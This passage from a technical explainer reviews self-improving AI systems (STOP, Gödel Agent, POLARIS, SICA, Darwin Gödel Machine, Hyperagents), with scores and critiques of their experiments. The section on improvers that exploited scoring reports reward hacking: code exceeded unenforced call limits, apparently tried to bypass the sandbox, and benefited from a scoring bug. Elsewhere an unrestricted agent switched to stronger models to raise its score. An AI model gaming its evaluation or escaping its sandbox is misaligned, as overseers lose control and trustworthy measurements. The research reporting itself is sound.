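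The temperature, T, starts at 1.0, which is far too high for scores between 0 and 1. The program has a 90% chance of accepting a drop from 60% to 50%, and a 55% chance of accepting even a drop from 60% to zero. It is supposed to multiply T by 0.6 after each round. But with Python's default settings, it sends at least five requests in parallel and uses up its limit of five in the first round, so T never falls. It also stores only its current solution, so it can discard a good program and return a worse one.

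GPT-4 also proposed a simpler strategy that changes only the sampling temperature. It keeps the temperature high while plenty of the budget remains, to get varied programs, and lowers it as the budget runs out, to get more conservative ones. This strategy is easy to code correctly, and it became part of the most elaborate improver that Zelikman and colleagues include in their paper.

### Multi-armed bandits

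The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds. Playing the machine with the best record earns money now, while trying the others might reveal a better one. A standard rule, the upper confidence bound, gives each option a bonus for having few trials. If an option has averaged a score of x over n of the N trials so far, its value is

x + √(2 ln N / n)

Suppose that after 20 trials, option A has averaged 0.70 over 15 of them and option B has averaged 0.60 over the other 5. A's value is 0.70 + 0.63 = 1.33 and B's is 0.60 + 1.09 = 1.69, so the rule tries B next. The rule suits STOP because its scores are noisy, so one good result may be luck.

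One of GPT-4's bandit algorithms chooses among sampling temperatures, but its list of temperatures starts empty, so the code crashes when it first looks for the best one. The other chooses which of three stored programs to work on, but it builds its prompt only once, at the beginning, from the starting solution, so GPT-4 receives the same prompt whichever program the algorithm picks.

### The improver after ten rounds

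The improver that Zelikman and colleagues print from the tenth round of one run combines several of these ideas:

1. It stores three copies of the starting solution with their scores. Better programs gradually replace them, so the list holds the top three.
2. It takes the three in turn and requests a batch of new programs for each. Higher scorers get bigger batches. For example, a solution that scores 80% gets 25% more programs than one that scores 60%, if 60% is the lowest score on the list.
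3. The temperature is the fraction of the budget that remains, but never less than 0.1.
4. With probability ε, initially 0.1, it doubles the temperature for a batch. This is an *epsilon-greedy* rule, which usually does the normal thing and occasionally explores.
5. A new program enters the list if it beats the stored solution whose turn it is. The improver counts how many such successes came from exploration and adjusts ε to match. If exploration produced two of eight successes, ε becomes 0.25.
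6. The search stops after three failures in a row. Any success resets the count to zero.

The code has the same fault as the second bandit. It writes the prompt once from the original solution, so the prompt never includes any of the three stored programs. They affect only the batch size and the score a new program has to beat. In effect, the improver sends GPT-4 the same prompt repeatedly at different temperatures and keeps the best answers.

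The improver may make only a few requests, because its code subtracts the number of answers it receives from the number of requests it has left. With the printed allowance of six requests and six answers per request, it would stop after going through the list once, leaving the falling temperature and the reset rule almost no time to have an effect. Its clearest advance over the seed is a more modest one. It keeps the starting solution on the list from the beginning, so, apart from noise in the scores, it cannot return anything worse.

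GPT-4 added these features over several rounds. Its first change tied the temperature to the number of calls, and its second introduced early stopping and variable batch sizes. It added random exploration in round 7 and the rule for adjusting ε in round 8. Zelikman and colleagues note that the changes generally became smaller and less creative over the rounds, even though the seed prompt specified novel and non-trivial ones. Later improvers tended to keep the central idea and add stored results, further hints or a new temperature schedule. This is not the pattern one would expect if each improver were better than the last at finding improvements, although a small change can still be valuable.

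Zelikman and colleagues identify two of the complete programs they print as improvers that STOP selected, this one and the three-temperature improver from the transfer tests. They say that STOP selected a variety of strategies and that others were only proposed, but they don't say how many of each. Some of the printed examples are very unlikely to have been selected, including the random letters, the crashing bandit, and a local search that tries to improve programs by swapping round brackets for square ones.

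### Were the strategies new?

The version of GPT-4 in these experiments was trained on data up to September 2021. Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a language model explores several lines of reasoning and extends the most promising ones, appeared in 2023 and closely resembles GPT-4's beam searches. As far as Zelikman and colleagues knew, the work on improving prompts with genetic algorithms also came after the cutoff. GPT-4 therefore could not have copied these scaffolds from the papers that made them known. On this reading, it worked out for itself how to organise calls to a language model in these ways.

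On a less generous reading, GPT-4 repeated textbook methods. A University of Edinburgh timeline dates the genetic algorithm to 1975 and simulated annealing to 1983, and a request to optimise something is an obvious cue for both. Zelikman and colleagues accept that GPT-4 did not invent these methods. They also mention a 2020 paper that used simulated annealing to paraphrase sentences, and they had no access to the details of GPT-4's training data. They claim that the automatic search for such methods and their application to a self-improving program were new. They add that human-designed scaffolds such as Tree of Thoughts and Parsel also apply existing optimisation techniques to language models, so a standard strict enough to dismiss GPT-4's ideas would dismiss those too.

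That is a fair defence, but it makes the quality of the adaptation matter more. The hard part of using an old algorithm in a new setting is deciding how to adapt each piece. In a genetic algorithm for programs, the language model should make the mutations, because the code usually still runs after its changes. Only a small share of GPT-4's genetic algorithms did this. The few that gave both mutation and crossover to the model went further than the textbook, but most look like recall with little adaptation.

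The same dispute has come up with newer systems. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that model-written search methods for games are more than memorised fragments of programs such as AlphaZero. Independent runs combined basic search concepts in different, non-standard ways, and the resulting rules adjusted themselves across more than 400 games. This is good evidence that the models did not copy a complete system, although the concepts they combined were familiar.

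Zelikman and colleagues did not rate STOP's scaffolds above those of human experts, but by 2026 model-written strategies were beating some human-designed ones. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts with a strategy that picks earlier solutions at random. If the best score has barely risen after a fixed number of steps, a language model writes a new strategy using records of how previous ones performed. The new strategy must pass a validity check before it takes over, which should catch code like the crashing bandit. With 100 iterations per task, EvoX outperformed rival systems with largely fixed strategies on 96% of the mathematics and systems tasks. On 172 competitive programming problems, its median score was 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best rival. These results support letting a model write the search strategy, but they provide little evidence about recursion, because people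 wrote the procedure that revises the strategies and it does not change.

### Improvers that exploited the scoring

STOP limits an improver's use of the language model and the score function. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce these limits, most of the first improvers still observed them. But improvers that ignored the limits scored better, so STOP kept those improvers. This does not require any intent on GPT-4's part, because STOP selects improvers by score and breaking an unenforced limit does not lower the score.

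STOP also failed to enforce its limits fully. It gives each improver a language-model object that counts its own use, but at least one proposed improver created new objects with larger allowances. With the printed settings, this program would have sent only one extra request, seven instead of six. In 0.42% of 10,000 attempts to improve the seed, GPT-4 also wrote code that appeared to bypass the sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted programs.

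A mistake in an early version of the parity score produced accuracies of more than 1,000%. The score was the number of predictions that matched the correct labels, divided by the number of labels. One program returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, which inflated the count without causing an error. This probably happened because NumPy, the Python library that did the comparison, compares every entry of a column with every entry of a row. For 20 predictions and 20 labels, that makes 400 comparisons instead of 20. Random guesses would match about 200 times, giving a score of 200/20, or 1,000%. A perfect program with the expected output would score 100%, so STOP would have ranked the random guesses higher. The published scoring code flattens both arrays before comparing them.

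## Gödel Agent, 2024: an agent that edits its own running code

STOP could rewrite only its improver, a single function, and not the loop that ran the rounds or the code that scored the results. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave a program access to nearly all of its own code: the parts that answer questions, decide what to change and make the changes. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but this program doesn't prove anything about its rewrites.

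### Two update rules

Yin and colleagues call the part of the agent that does the task the *policy*, π. In practice it is a Python function that receives a question and returns an answer, usually by calling a language model. Its score after t updates is r_t = U(E, π_t), where U is the utility and E is the environment. In the main experiments, E is a set of practice questions with known answers.

Earlier systems that improved agents automatically followed this rule:

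π_{t+1} = I(π_t, r_t)

The improvement procedure I has no subscript because it never changes. Meta Agent Search, which Hu, Lu and Clune introduced a little earlier in 2024, works this way. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) notes that it uses a fixed meta agent to design new agents. The new agents are programs, so their designs can vary widely.

Gödel Agent follows a different rule:

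(π_{t+1}, I_{t+1}) = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t, g)

The improvement procedure now has a subscript, and it appears among its own inputs and outputs. The new symbol g is the goal, which the agent receives as a prompt.

The rule resembles STOP's, but STOP scored every candidate improver. In Gödel Agent, r_t is the score of the policy alone, so a change to the improvement code affects r_t only through the policies that this code later writes. This saves a lot of computation because the system doesn't have to test every new improver, but it also means the system has no direct measure of whether the improver has become better or worse.

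### Four actions and a function that calls itself

At the start, I consists of two functions. The decision function sends the language model the agent's code, its latest score and the goal, and gets back a list of actions. The action function carries them out. There are four basic actions, and the agent can write more:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Inspect itself | Reads the agent's current code, including the code that does the reading |
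| Interact | Runs the policy on the practice questions and records the score |
| Update itself | Replaces the policy, the improvement code or both with code from the model |
| Continue | Calls the decision function again to get a new list of actions |

In a typical round, the agent might read its code, score the solver, look at some wrong answers, install a new solver, score that and continue. Yin and colleagues compare this process to test-time computing, in which a model does extra work before it answers.

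The agent edits its code while it is running. Python looks up a function by name each time code calls it, so a program can attach the name "solver" to a new function, and the next call will run the new one. Programmers call this *monkey patching*. A call that has already begun, however, finishes in the old code. If the agent's main function were an ordinary loop, it would keep running the old version indefinitely, even after the agent rewrote it. Yin and colleagues therefore wrote the main function to call itself by name at the end of each round, so that the next round runs the latest version.

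### What replaces the proof

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes later systems as using executable feedback where a Gödel machine's proofs are unavailable. In Gödel Agent, this feedback is the policy's score on the practice questions. The update action installs new code immediately, and the agent learns how well it works only when it next runs the solver. No rule requires a change to raise the score in order to be kept. If the score falls, the language model decides whether to restore the old version, try to repair the new one or try a different approach.

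Yin and colleagues wanted to remove human design from the procedure, but some remained. The goal prompt tells the agent to analyse before acting and to study low-scoring examples. It suggests known techniques, such as having several models debate an answer or assigning them different roles, and it forbids changing the interface of any function. Yin and colleagues also supplied four aids, not strictly needed by the core design, that let the agent reason before acting, recover from errors, run code and call a language model.

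### The main comparison

Yin and colleagues tested the agent on four benchmarks. GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, made the decisions and wrote the code, while the policies used the older GPT-3.5 to answer questions. The starting policy was a *chain-of-thought* prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning. For each benchmark, they ran six independent cycles of up to 30 iterations. Three of the benchmarks had 128 practice questions and 800 test questions each. GPQA, the smallest, had 32 practice questions and 166 test questions, and they ran its test five times.

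| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent, restricted | Gödel Agent, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics in ten languages) | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 64.2 ± 3.4 | 90.6 ± 2.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 64.2 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 80.9 ± 0.8 | 90.5 ± 1.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 65.4 ± 3.3 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 70.9 ± 3.1 | 87.9 ± 2.2 |
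| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.2 ± 3.1 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 34.9 ± 3.3 | 55.7 ± 3.1 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on DROP, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The margins are 95% intervals.

Under the restrictions, which kept the solvers on GPT-3.5, Gödel Agent clearly beat Meta Agent Search on MGSM. On DROP, their confidence intervals just touch. Its leads of 1.3 points on MMLU and 0.3 on GPQA are well within the margins of error. These margins come from resampling the test results, so they leave out the variation between cycles of self-improvement. Yin and colleagues report one figure per benchmark and do not explain how they got it from six cycles.

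The Gödel Agent paper also takes its scores for all the rival methods from the paper by Hu, Lu and Clune instead of running the methods again. On MGSM, the best solver that Gödel Agent found asks GPT-3.5 for five step-by-step answers and returns the most common one. This is a well-known method called *self-consistency*, which has a borrowed score of 28.2%. The agent's version, which scored 36 points higher, also gives the model the role of "math problem solver", tells it to verify each step and requires an integer answer. Either these few added lines account for the gap, or the borrowed score is a poor guide to how self-consistency would have performed in the new set-up. An analysis that the agent wrote during a run gives some support to the second explanation, because it describes a solver that makes a single call, asks for an integer and already gets 45% of the practice questions right.

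The other winning solvers are also variations on self-consistency. For DROP, the agent used three expert roles with five answers each, so the solver generates 15 answers to the chain-of-thought baseline's one. For MMLU, it added worked examples, one of which has the placeholder text "Lorem Ipsum?" as its question. Yin and colleagues describe the GPQA solver as highly diverse, but the code they print uses one role, "science professor", and a temperature of zero. At that temperature a model nearly always gives the same answer, so a vote among five can achieve very little.

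The two methods also differed in cost. Yin and colleagues put a complete run of 30 iterations at about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. If the $15 covers one cycle, six cycles cost about $90, which is still much less. Gödel Agent got equal or better scores for less money, but this doesn't establish that self-editing was responsible, because the two systems also differ in their prompts, tools and feedback. Chen and colleagues therefore class this as a comparison with another method at a different cost, not as a same-start comparison.

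### The unrestricted version

The last column of the table differs from the others because the agent ran without restrictions and could choose which model its solvers used. On some tasks it wrote solvers that called stronger models such as GPT-4o. Yin and colleagues give this as the main reason for the higher scores.

On this account, accuracy on MGSM rose from 64.2% to 90.6% largely because the agent switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Nobody trained a model during the run. How much the agent's code contributed is unclear. In an appendix, Yin and colleagues report a test on MGSM that used GPT-4o with the starting prompts, and accuracy stayed around 30%, only slightly above the 28.0% for GPT-3.5 with chain of thought. If GPT-4o answered the questions in that test, it achieved little without the agent's code, which fits badly with their explanation. If GPT-3.5 answered them, as in the main comparison,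 the test doesn't show what GPT-4o could do alone. The unrestricted result does show that the agent could find the easiest way to raise its score without a specific instruction to do so. STOP's improvers did something similar when they exceeded limits that nobody enforced.

### Ablations and a hundred trials

Yin and colleagues removed each of the four added aids in turn and ran the agent on MGSM again:

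| Version | MGSM score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 64.2 | |
| Without calls to a language model as a ready-made tool | 60.4 | −3.8 |
| Without the tool for running code | 57.1 | −7.1 |
| Without reasoning before acting | 50.8 | −13.4 |
| Without error handling | 49.4 | −14.8 |

When an action fails, Gödel Agent's error handling drops the remaining actions in its list and carries the error message into the next round. Without error handling, or without the step that makes it reason first, the agent scored below Meta Agent Search's 53.4% on MGSM. People wrote both aids before the run began, so the agent's lead over Meta Agent Search, which uses a fixed designer, depended on human additions to the improvement procedure. None of the four ablations removes the agent's distinguishing feature, its ability to edit that procedure.

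In a separate robustness test, Yin and colleagues ran 100 optimisation trials on MGSM. The score dropped temporarily in 92% of them, 14% finished with a solver worse than the starting one, and 4% ended unexpectedly. Frequent drops are to be expected because the agent installs changes before measuring them. The agent did not store the best solver so far, starting with the original, an omission similar to one in STOP's seed. Doing so could have made the 14% much lower.

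Some of the intermediate code made little sense. One solver from the sixth iteration on MGSM doesn't call a language model at all. It collects the numbers in the question and adds them up if it finds the English word "sum" or "total", although most of the questions are not in English. It has similar rules for subtraction and multiplication, and otherwise answers 0. By the twentieth iteration of the same run, a comment in the code refers to a meaningless "rabbit-proof syntax tactline". Yin and colleagues emphasise that the agent usually recovered from bad changes, and the results support this, since 86% of trials ended at or above the starting score.

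### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player gets four numbers and must combine them with the four basic operations to make 24, using each number once. For 1, 2, 4 and 6, one solution is 4 × 6 × (2 − 1).

In one run, the agent began with a solver that asked a language model to solve the puzzle. After six failed attempts to improve this solver, the agent discarded it and wrote an ordinary search program, which scored 100%. The program picks two numbers, combines them, puts the result back with the others and repeats until one number is left. It can choose from 12 ordered pairs in the first step, 6 in the second and 2 in the third, with 4 operations for each pair. It therefore has to try at most 48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216 sequences, which takes a computer very little time.

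Replacing the language model with brute-force search is probably the agent's best discovery. A system that could only reword prompts could not have removed the model, and a person building a language-model agent might not have thought to. But it works only because the puzzle is small enough to search exhaustively, as STOP's parity puzzles were. It is also a change to the solver, and the agent may have found it using its original improvement procedure.

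In other runs the agent kept a solver based on the language model and refined it. Having code check the answers added more than 10 points, and retrying puzzles with additional data added more than 15. Yin and colleagues also compared several starting policies, from Tree of Thoughts down to prompts that deliberately produced answers in the wrong format. Runs with a weak start improved more but took longer, and none surpassed the results with Tree of Thoughts. Yin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time could hardly get an agent past the best methods people had designed. The search program's perfect score seems to contradict this, but the comparison of starting policies presumably includes only runs in which the agent did not find that program.

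### Edits to the improvement code

Every gain described so far came from a better solver, so a system following the first rule, with a fixed I, could in principle have produced all of them. The case that Gödel Agent is different depends on what it did to its own improvement code, and there is little evidence about that.

Yin and colleagues report some edits of this kind from the Game of 24. The agent began using a Python library that traces errors in more detail, made parts of the optimisation run in parallel, improved its logs and removed redundant code. These changes are sensible; for example, a model is more likely to fix a bug if it receives a full error trace instead of a single line. But Yin and colleagues did not measure the effect of any of the changes, and all the programs they print are solvers.

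Of the 100 trials, 4% ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement code and could no longer repair anything. This is the only figure that bears directly on the agent's edits to that code. Lenat had the same trouble when he let Eurisko rewrite its control loop.

The appendix test with GPT-4o also does not separate self-editing from ordinary search by a fixed program. Yin and colleagues meant it as a comparison with random sampling. They drew 30 independent samples with the starting prompts, and accuracy stayed flat while the agent's score climbed. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that repeating the starting prompts does not improve them.

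Two experiments could have tested whether the agent's edits to its improvement code helped, and at $15 a run neither would have been expensive. The first would let the agent edit its solver but not its improvement code, with everything else unchanged. The second, a same-start comparison, would apply the original improvement code and the code from the end of a run separately to the original chain-of-thought solver, and compare the results. It would also need to clear the agent's memory, which grows throughout a run, because an agent that improves its solver faster in round 25 than in round 5 may simply have a longer record of what failed.

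*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* raises a more basic concern about Gödel Agent and several related systems. Their papers report gains at the end of a run, which do not show whether any single edit was aimed at the failure that prompted it. If the edits were not aimed at those failures, the agent would be closer to finding improvements by luck than to diagnosing faults, even if its final solver were excellent.

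Yin and colleagues suggest that self-editing may get harder as it goes on. A program that can understand all of its code at the start may lose this ability as the code becomes more complex. They did not investigate when this happens.

### Small models and the 2026 repair

Later attempts to run Gödel Agent on smaller models show how much it depended on GPT-4o. In *From Frontier to Frugal*, Akbar, Qu and colleagues ran the original code with Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, which both answered the questions and rewrote the code. They had to instruct the model never to conclude that no improvement was needed, because small models tended to stop early. Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.7% on MMLU and from 75.3% to 76.6% on MGSM. If each test set had 800 questions, as in the original study, the margin of error on each score would be about three points, so neither gain is clearly more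 than noise. Before any self-editing, Qwen3-4B scored higher on MGSM than GPT-3.5 did with the best solver from 2024.

Kakade, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *POLARIS*, had more trouble running the original framework. They used Qwen2.5-7B, an older model with seven billion weights, on two graphics processors with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Gödel Agent stores 20 practice questions with their answers and feedback after each evaluation, along with its last ten steps, so its input keeps growing. When Kakade and colleagues limited the history to five messages, most runs still ran out of memory. With a limit of three, fewer did, but the agent got stuck in loops and called tools that did not exist.

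Their remedy, POLARIS, breaks the rewriting into small, prescribed steps:

1. Run the solver on the practice questions and collect three or five failures.
2. For each failure, have the model write a diagnosis, a plan for revising the solver and advice on avoiding similar mistakes.
3. Condense these notes into one or two general strategies that are not already on file.
4. Write a minimal patch for each strategy, containing only the lines that change.
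5. Merge the patches into the solver and check that it runs, with up to three retries.

They let each run continue for ten hours and counted it as successful if a change to the solver raised its test score. The benchmarks were MGSM, DROP, GPQA and LitBench, which tests whether a model can tell which piece of creative writing readers preferred. Added up over all four, the results were as follows:

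| System | Runs | Improved | Ran without improving | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent with Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 1 | 15 | 24 |
| POLARIS with Qwen2.5-7B | 80 | 35 | 13 | 32 |
| POLARIS with Qwen3-8B | 20 | 13 | 3 | 4 |

Going from 1 run in 40 to 35 in 80 is a large change in reliability, though 40% of the POLARIS runs still failed outright. Success also depended on the model. The slightly larger and newer Qwen3-8B succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, while three other models with about seven or eight billion weights failed consistently in early tests.

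The size of the gains is less certain. Kakade and colleagues report that, with three failures per round, scores improved over self-consistency by about 9% on GPQA and LitBench and about 4% on the other two benchmarks. These are the best results from any successful run, so luck must account for part of them. The GPQA test had only 100 questions, so a single score has a standard error of nearly five points.

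The patch that Kakade and colleagues choose as their main example is also less useful than it looks. It splits the model's reasoning into steps and prompts the model to validate each one. If a step fails, the code adds a note to the reasoning but still returns the original answer, so the checks require extra calls and cannot correct mistakes.

Like the original, POLARIS has no rule for rejecting a change that lowers the score. Kakade and colleagues left out rollbacks to observe how the process behaves without them. For practical use, they recommend keeping the best solver as a "champion" and replacing it only with a clearly better challenger.

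POLARIS repairs the solver more reliably because people specified the repair procedure in more detail. Kakade and colleagues wrote the prompts for diagnosis, strategy, patching and merging, and they list this dependence on human-written templates as a limitation. The agent can in principle still rewrite its own improvement code, but every update they show changes the solver. This design moves away from the original aim of letting the agent work out its own way of improving. Yin and colleagues had already suggested a step in that direction, since the first item on their list of future work is to give the agent better human-designed optimisation modules, such as genetic algorithms.

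## Hyperagents, 2026: making the rewriting procedure editable in any domain

Gödel Agent practised on questions about mathematics, science and reading, but improving at those does little to prepare a program for editing its own code. In 2025, two systems had their agents practise fixing bugs in software projects, and the agents used the same skills to edit their own code.

### Coding agents that work on their own code

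*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) introduced SICA, which keeps an archive of its earlier versions. In each round, the best version studies the archive, chooses an improvement and writes the next version. Half of a version's rating comes from its benchmark scores, and the rest from low cost and speed. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, accuracy rose from 17% to 53% on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. One useful change replaced a tool that overwrote whole files with tools that edit only selected lines. But the 53% is the best of 16 scores on problems that the loop also used to choose versions. The scores were also erratic, jumping from 27% in round 13 to 53% in round 14. SICA gained little on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, where the reasoning model it called already did well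 by itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), also has a coding agent edit itself. It keeps an archive of versions and sometimes branches from one that isn't the best, since a change that adds little to the score now may make a more valuable change possible later. Its score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on part of SWE-bench, as *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

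In both systems, a version that codes better may also edit itself better, so choosing the best coders tends to favour the best self-editors. This doesn't hold for paper review, where an agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. Getting better at these predictions doesn't make the agent better at editing Python, so a system that chooses parents by their reviewing scores no longer favours good editors.

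The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a fixed step that suited only coding. Before each change, a language model received a human-written prompt containing the agent's code, a log of its work on one bug, its attempted fix, the hidden tests and their results. The model had to propose one general improvement and write it up as a bug report, which the agent then worked on like any other. The agent could change how it carried out the improvement, but not how the system chose it.

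### One editable program

In *Hyperagents* (March 2026, revised November 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed that fixed step. A *hyperagent* is a Python program that contains a *task agent*, which does the task, and a *meta agent*, which can edit any of the program's code, including its own. Zhang and colleagues call the whole system DGM-H because it takes its archive from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

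The first hyperagent is deliberately crude. Its task agent sends the task to a language model once and returns the answer. Its meta agent is a language model with a command line and a file editor, instructed only to modify any part of the codebase at a given location. The program also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left, but the printed instruction includes neither, and it does not specify a goal.

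Each round has four steps:

1. The system draws one or more parents from the archive, which at first holds only the initial hyperagent.
2. Each parent's meta agent edits a copy of the parent's code, producing a child.
3. The child attempts a few training tasks and, if it does well enough, the rest.
4. If the child runs, it joins the archive with its score.

If *a* is the parent, step 2 is

a′ = a.modify(a, archive)

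As in STOP, the same program appears once as the editor and once as the text to edit.

The draw in step 1 favours hyperagents with high scores and few children. If a hyperagent has score α and n working children, and m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, its weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

Suppose the archive holds only hyperagent A and its two children, B and C. With the scores below, m is 0.60:

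| Hyperagent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance in each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 2 | 0.731 × 1/3 = 0.244 | 24% |
| B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.500 × 1 = 0.500 | 49% |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.269 × 1 = 0.269 | 27% |

A has the highest score but the lowest chance, because the system has already built on it twice.

The rule depends on how many children a hyperagent has, not how good they are, so it doesn't directly reward a hyperagent for having an excellent meta agent. Good meta agents spread only because their children tend to score well and inherit the code. Selection is still stronger than in Gödel Agent, which had a single line of versions and no competition between them.

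Hyperagents cannot change the scoring code, the tasks, the language models, the number of rounds or, except in one experiment, the rule for drawing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to stop hyperagents from gaming the evaluation and to keep runs comparable.

### Results on coding, paper review and robots

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report the median with a 95% bootstrap interval. With so few runs, each interval extends from the lowest result to the highest.

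In 80 rounds, DGM-H improved its score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231–0.280). The Darwin Gödel Machine, with the same models and number of rounds, had improved from 0.142 to 0.307. The gains are similar, so DGM-H lost little by working without an instruction step that people had designed for coding.

Each run lasted 100 rounds and covered both paper review and robot control. In the robot task, the agent wrote a *reward function*, which scored a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learned by trial and error. During the search, the agent wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, it had to write a reward that would get the robot's torso as high as possible, which requires jumping.

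| Method | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Initial hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| DGM-H with the initial meta agent throughout | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
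| DGM-H, complete | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Existing human-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement. Zhang and colleagues point out that the initial agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, so that score doesn't measure the model's ability to judge papers. About half of the papers in the data were accepted, so random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. The human-written reviewer's score of 0.630 is a better baseline. The 0.710 is 8 points higher, but the test had 100 papers, so a single score has a margin of error of about 9 points.

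The robot result is more convincing as a test of generalisation. A reward that measures torso height makes the robot stand as tall as it can, for a score of 0.348. DGM-H's agents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump, although they had only practised writing rewards for walking. Their main advance was listing the variables the simulator provides, because earlier versions kept using variables that did not exist.

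### What the ablations compare

The row with the initial meta agent throughout is the control that STOP and Gödel Agent lacked. The initial hyperagent a⁰ does all the editing, so the update becomes

a′ = a⁰.modify(a, archive)

On both tasks, the worst run of the complete system beat the best run of the control. Letting the meta agent change therefore made a large difference. (Zhang and colleagues report p < 0.05 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With one data point per run, the exact two-sided test cannot go below 0.0625, so they must have used a one-sided test, an approximation or more data points.)

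But the control had a very weak meta agent. In 100 rounds, its best run reached only 0.130 on paper review, far below chance, so it was still failing to produce usable answers. This may also have lowered its robot scores, because an agent that got none of its first ten paper decisions right received zeros for all its remaining tasks, including the robot ones. Among other changes, hyperagents added a summary of earlier results and the goal of finding weaknesses to their own meta agents' instructions. A person could have put both in the seed with a few lines of code. Much of the measured benefit of self-editing may come from this one change, which would work only once.

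The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gives some idea of what a better fixed instruction can do. Zhang and colleagues rewrote its prompt to include the new tasks and their results, and it scored 0.590 and 0.348. DGM-H's medians are higher, but neither difference is statistically significant. DGM-H has matched a system that people adapted to each domain, without such adaptation. Whether it would beat a fixed meta agent with a sensible general prompt is still open.

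Removing the archive hurt performance about as much as keeping the meta agent unchanged. Without the archive, each child replaces its parent even if the child is worse, as in Gödel Agent.

### A test of the meta agent alone

To find out whether the meta agents had become better at improving other agents, Zhang and colleagues defined *improvement@k*. A meta agent M receives a task agent A and can produce up to k new versions from A and its descendants. M itself does not change. The version with the best validation score then takes the test:

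imp@k(M, A) = test score of the chosen version − test score of A

The new task was to grade solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems as incorrect, partly correct, almost correct or correct. The test measured agreement with human experts on 100 solutions, and k was 50.

Zhang and colleagues took the hyperagent with the highest growth score from each of the five runs on paper review and robots. The growth score is the average improvement of a hyperagent's descendants over it, with each improvement multiplied by 0.6 for each generation of descent. If a hyperagent scores 0.50, its two children score 0.60 and 0.70, and a grandchild scores 0.80, its growth score is (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.36)/3 = 0.096. This comes closer to measuring a meta agent's skill than the rule for drawing parents, which uses a hyperagent's own score.

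On mathematics grading, the transferred hyperagents had a median imp@50 of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the initial meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, which were chosen in the same way but still used its fixed instruction step, also had a median of 0.0.

In their October census, Chen and colleagues did not count this as a same-start comparison because the task agent moved to the new domain together with the meta agent. The transferred meta agent might have done well only because it had a better program to work on. The census covered papers up to 17 October. The November version of *Hyperagents* transfers the two parts separately, by removing the edits to one part and keeping the edits to the other:

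| What moved to the new task | imp@50 in the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

Comparing the "neither" and "meta agent only" rows answers this objection. The two meta agents start from the same task agent, have 50 rounds each and are scored on the same held-out test. The later one scores 0.62 higher, and all five of its scores are above all five of the earlier one's. If the meta agents were equally good, that would happen by chance only once in 252 times.

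Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the budgets are equal in rounds but not necessarily in computation. A rewritten meta agent can make more calls to the language model in each round, up to a time limit. Chen and colleagues warn that an equal number of proposals does not guarantee equal token use. The improver gain is therefore measured per round, and its size per dollar is unknown.

As before, the gain is measured from a weak starting point. The initial task agent scored 0.0 because its grades were in the wrong format. ProofAutoGrader, a human-written prompt for this benchmark, scored 0.670 on the same test, more than the transferred meta agents typically reached in 50 rounds. The meta agents had learned from paper review and robot rewards how to get an unfamiliar task working, which the seed could not do, and this skill carried over to mathematics. The experiment does not test whether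 they would also beat the seed at improving an agent that already worked.

### What the meta agents wrote for themselves

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to several tools that the hyperagents added without being specifically told to. One is a *performance tracker*, which records every generation's score in a file. Once it has at least ten records, it can compute a trend by subtracting the average of the previous five scores from the average of the latest five.

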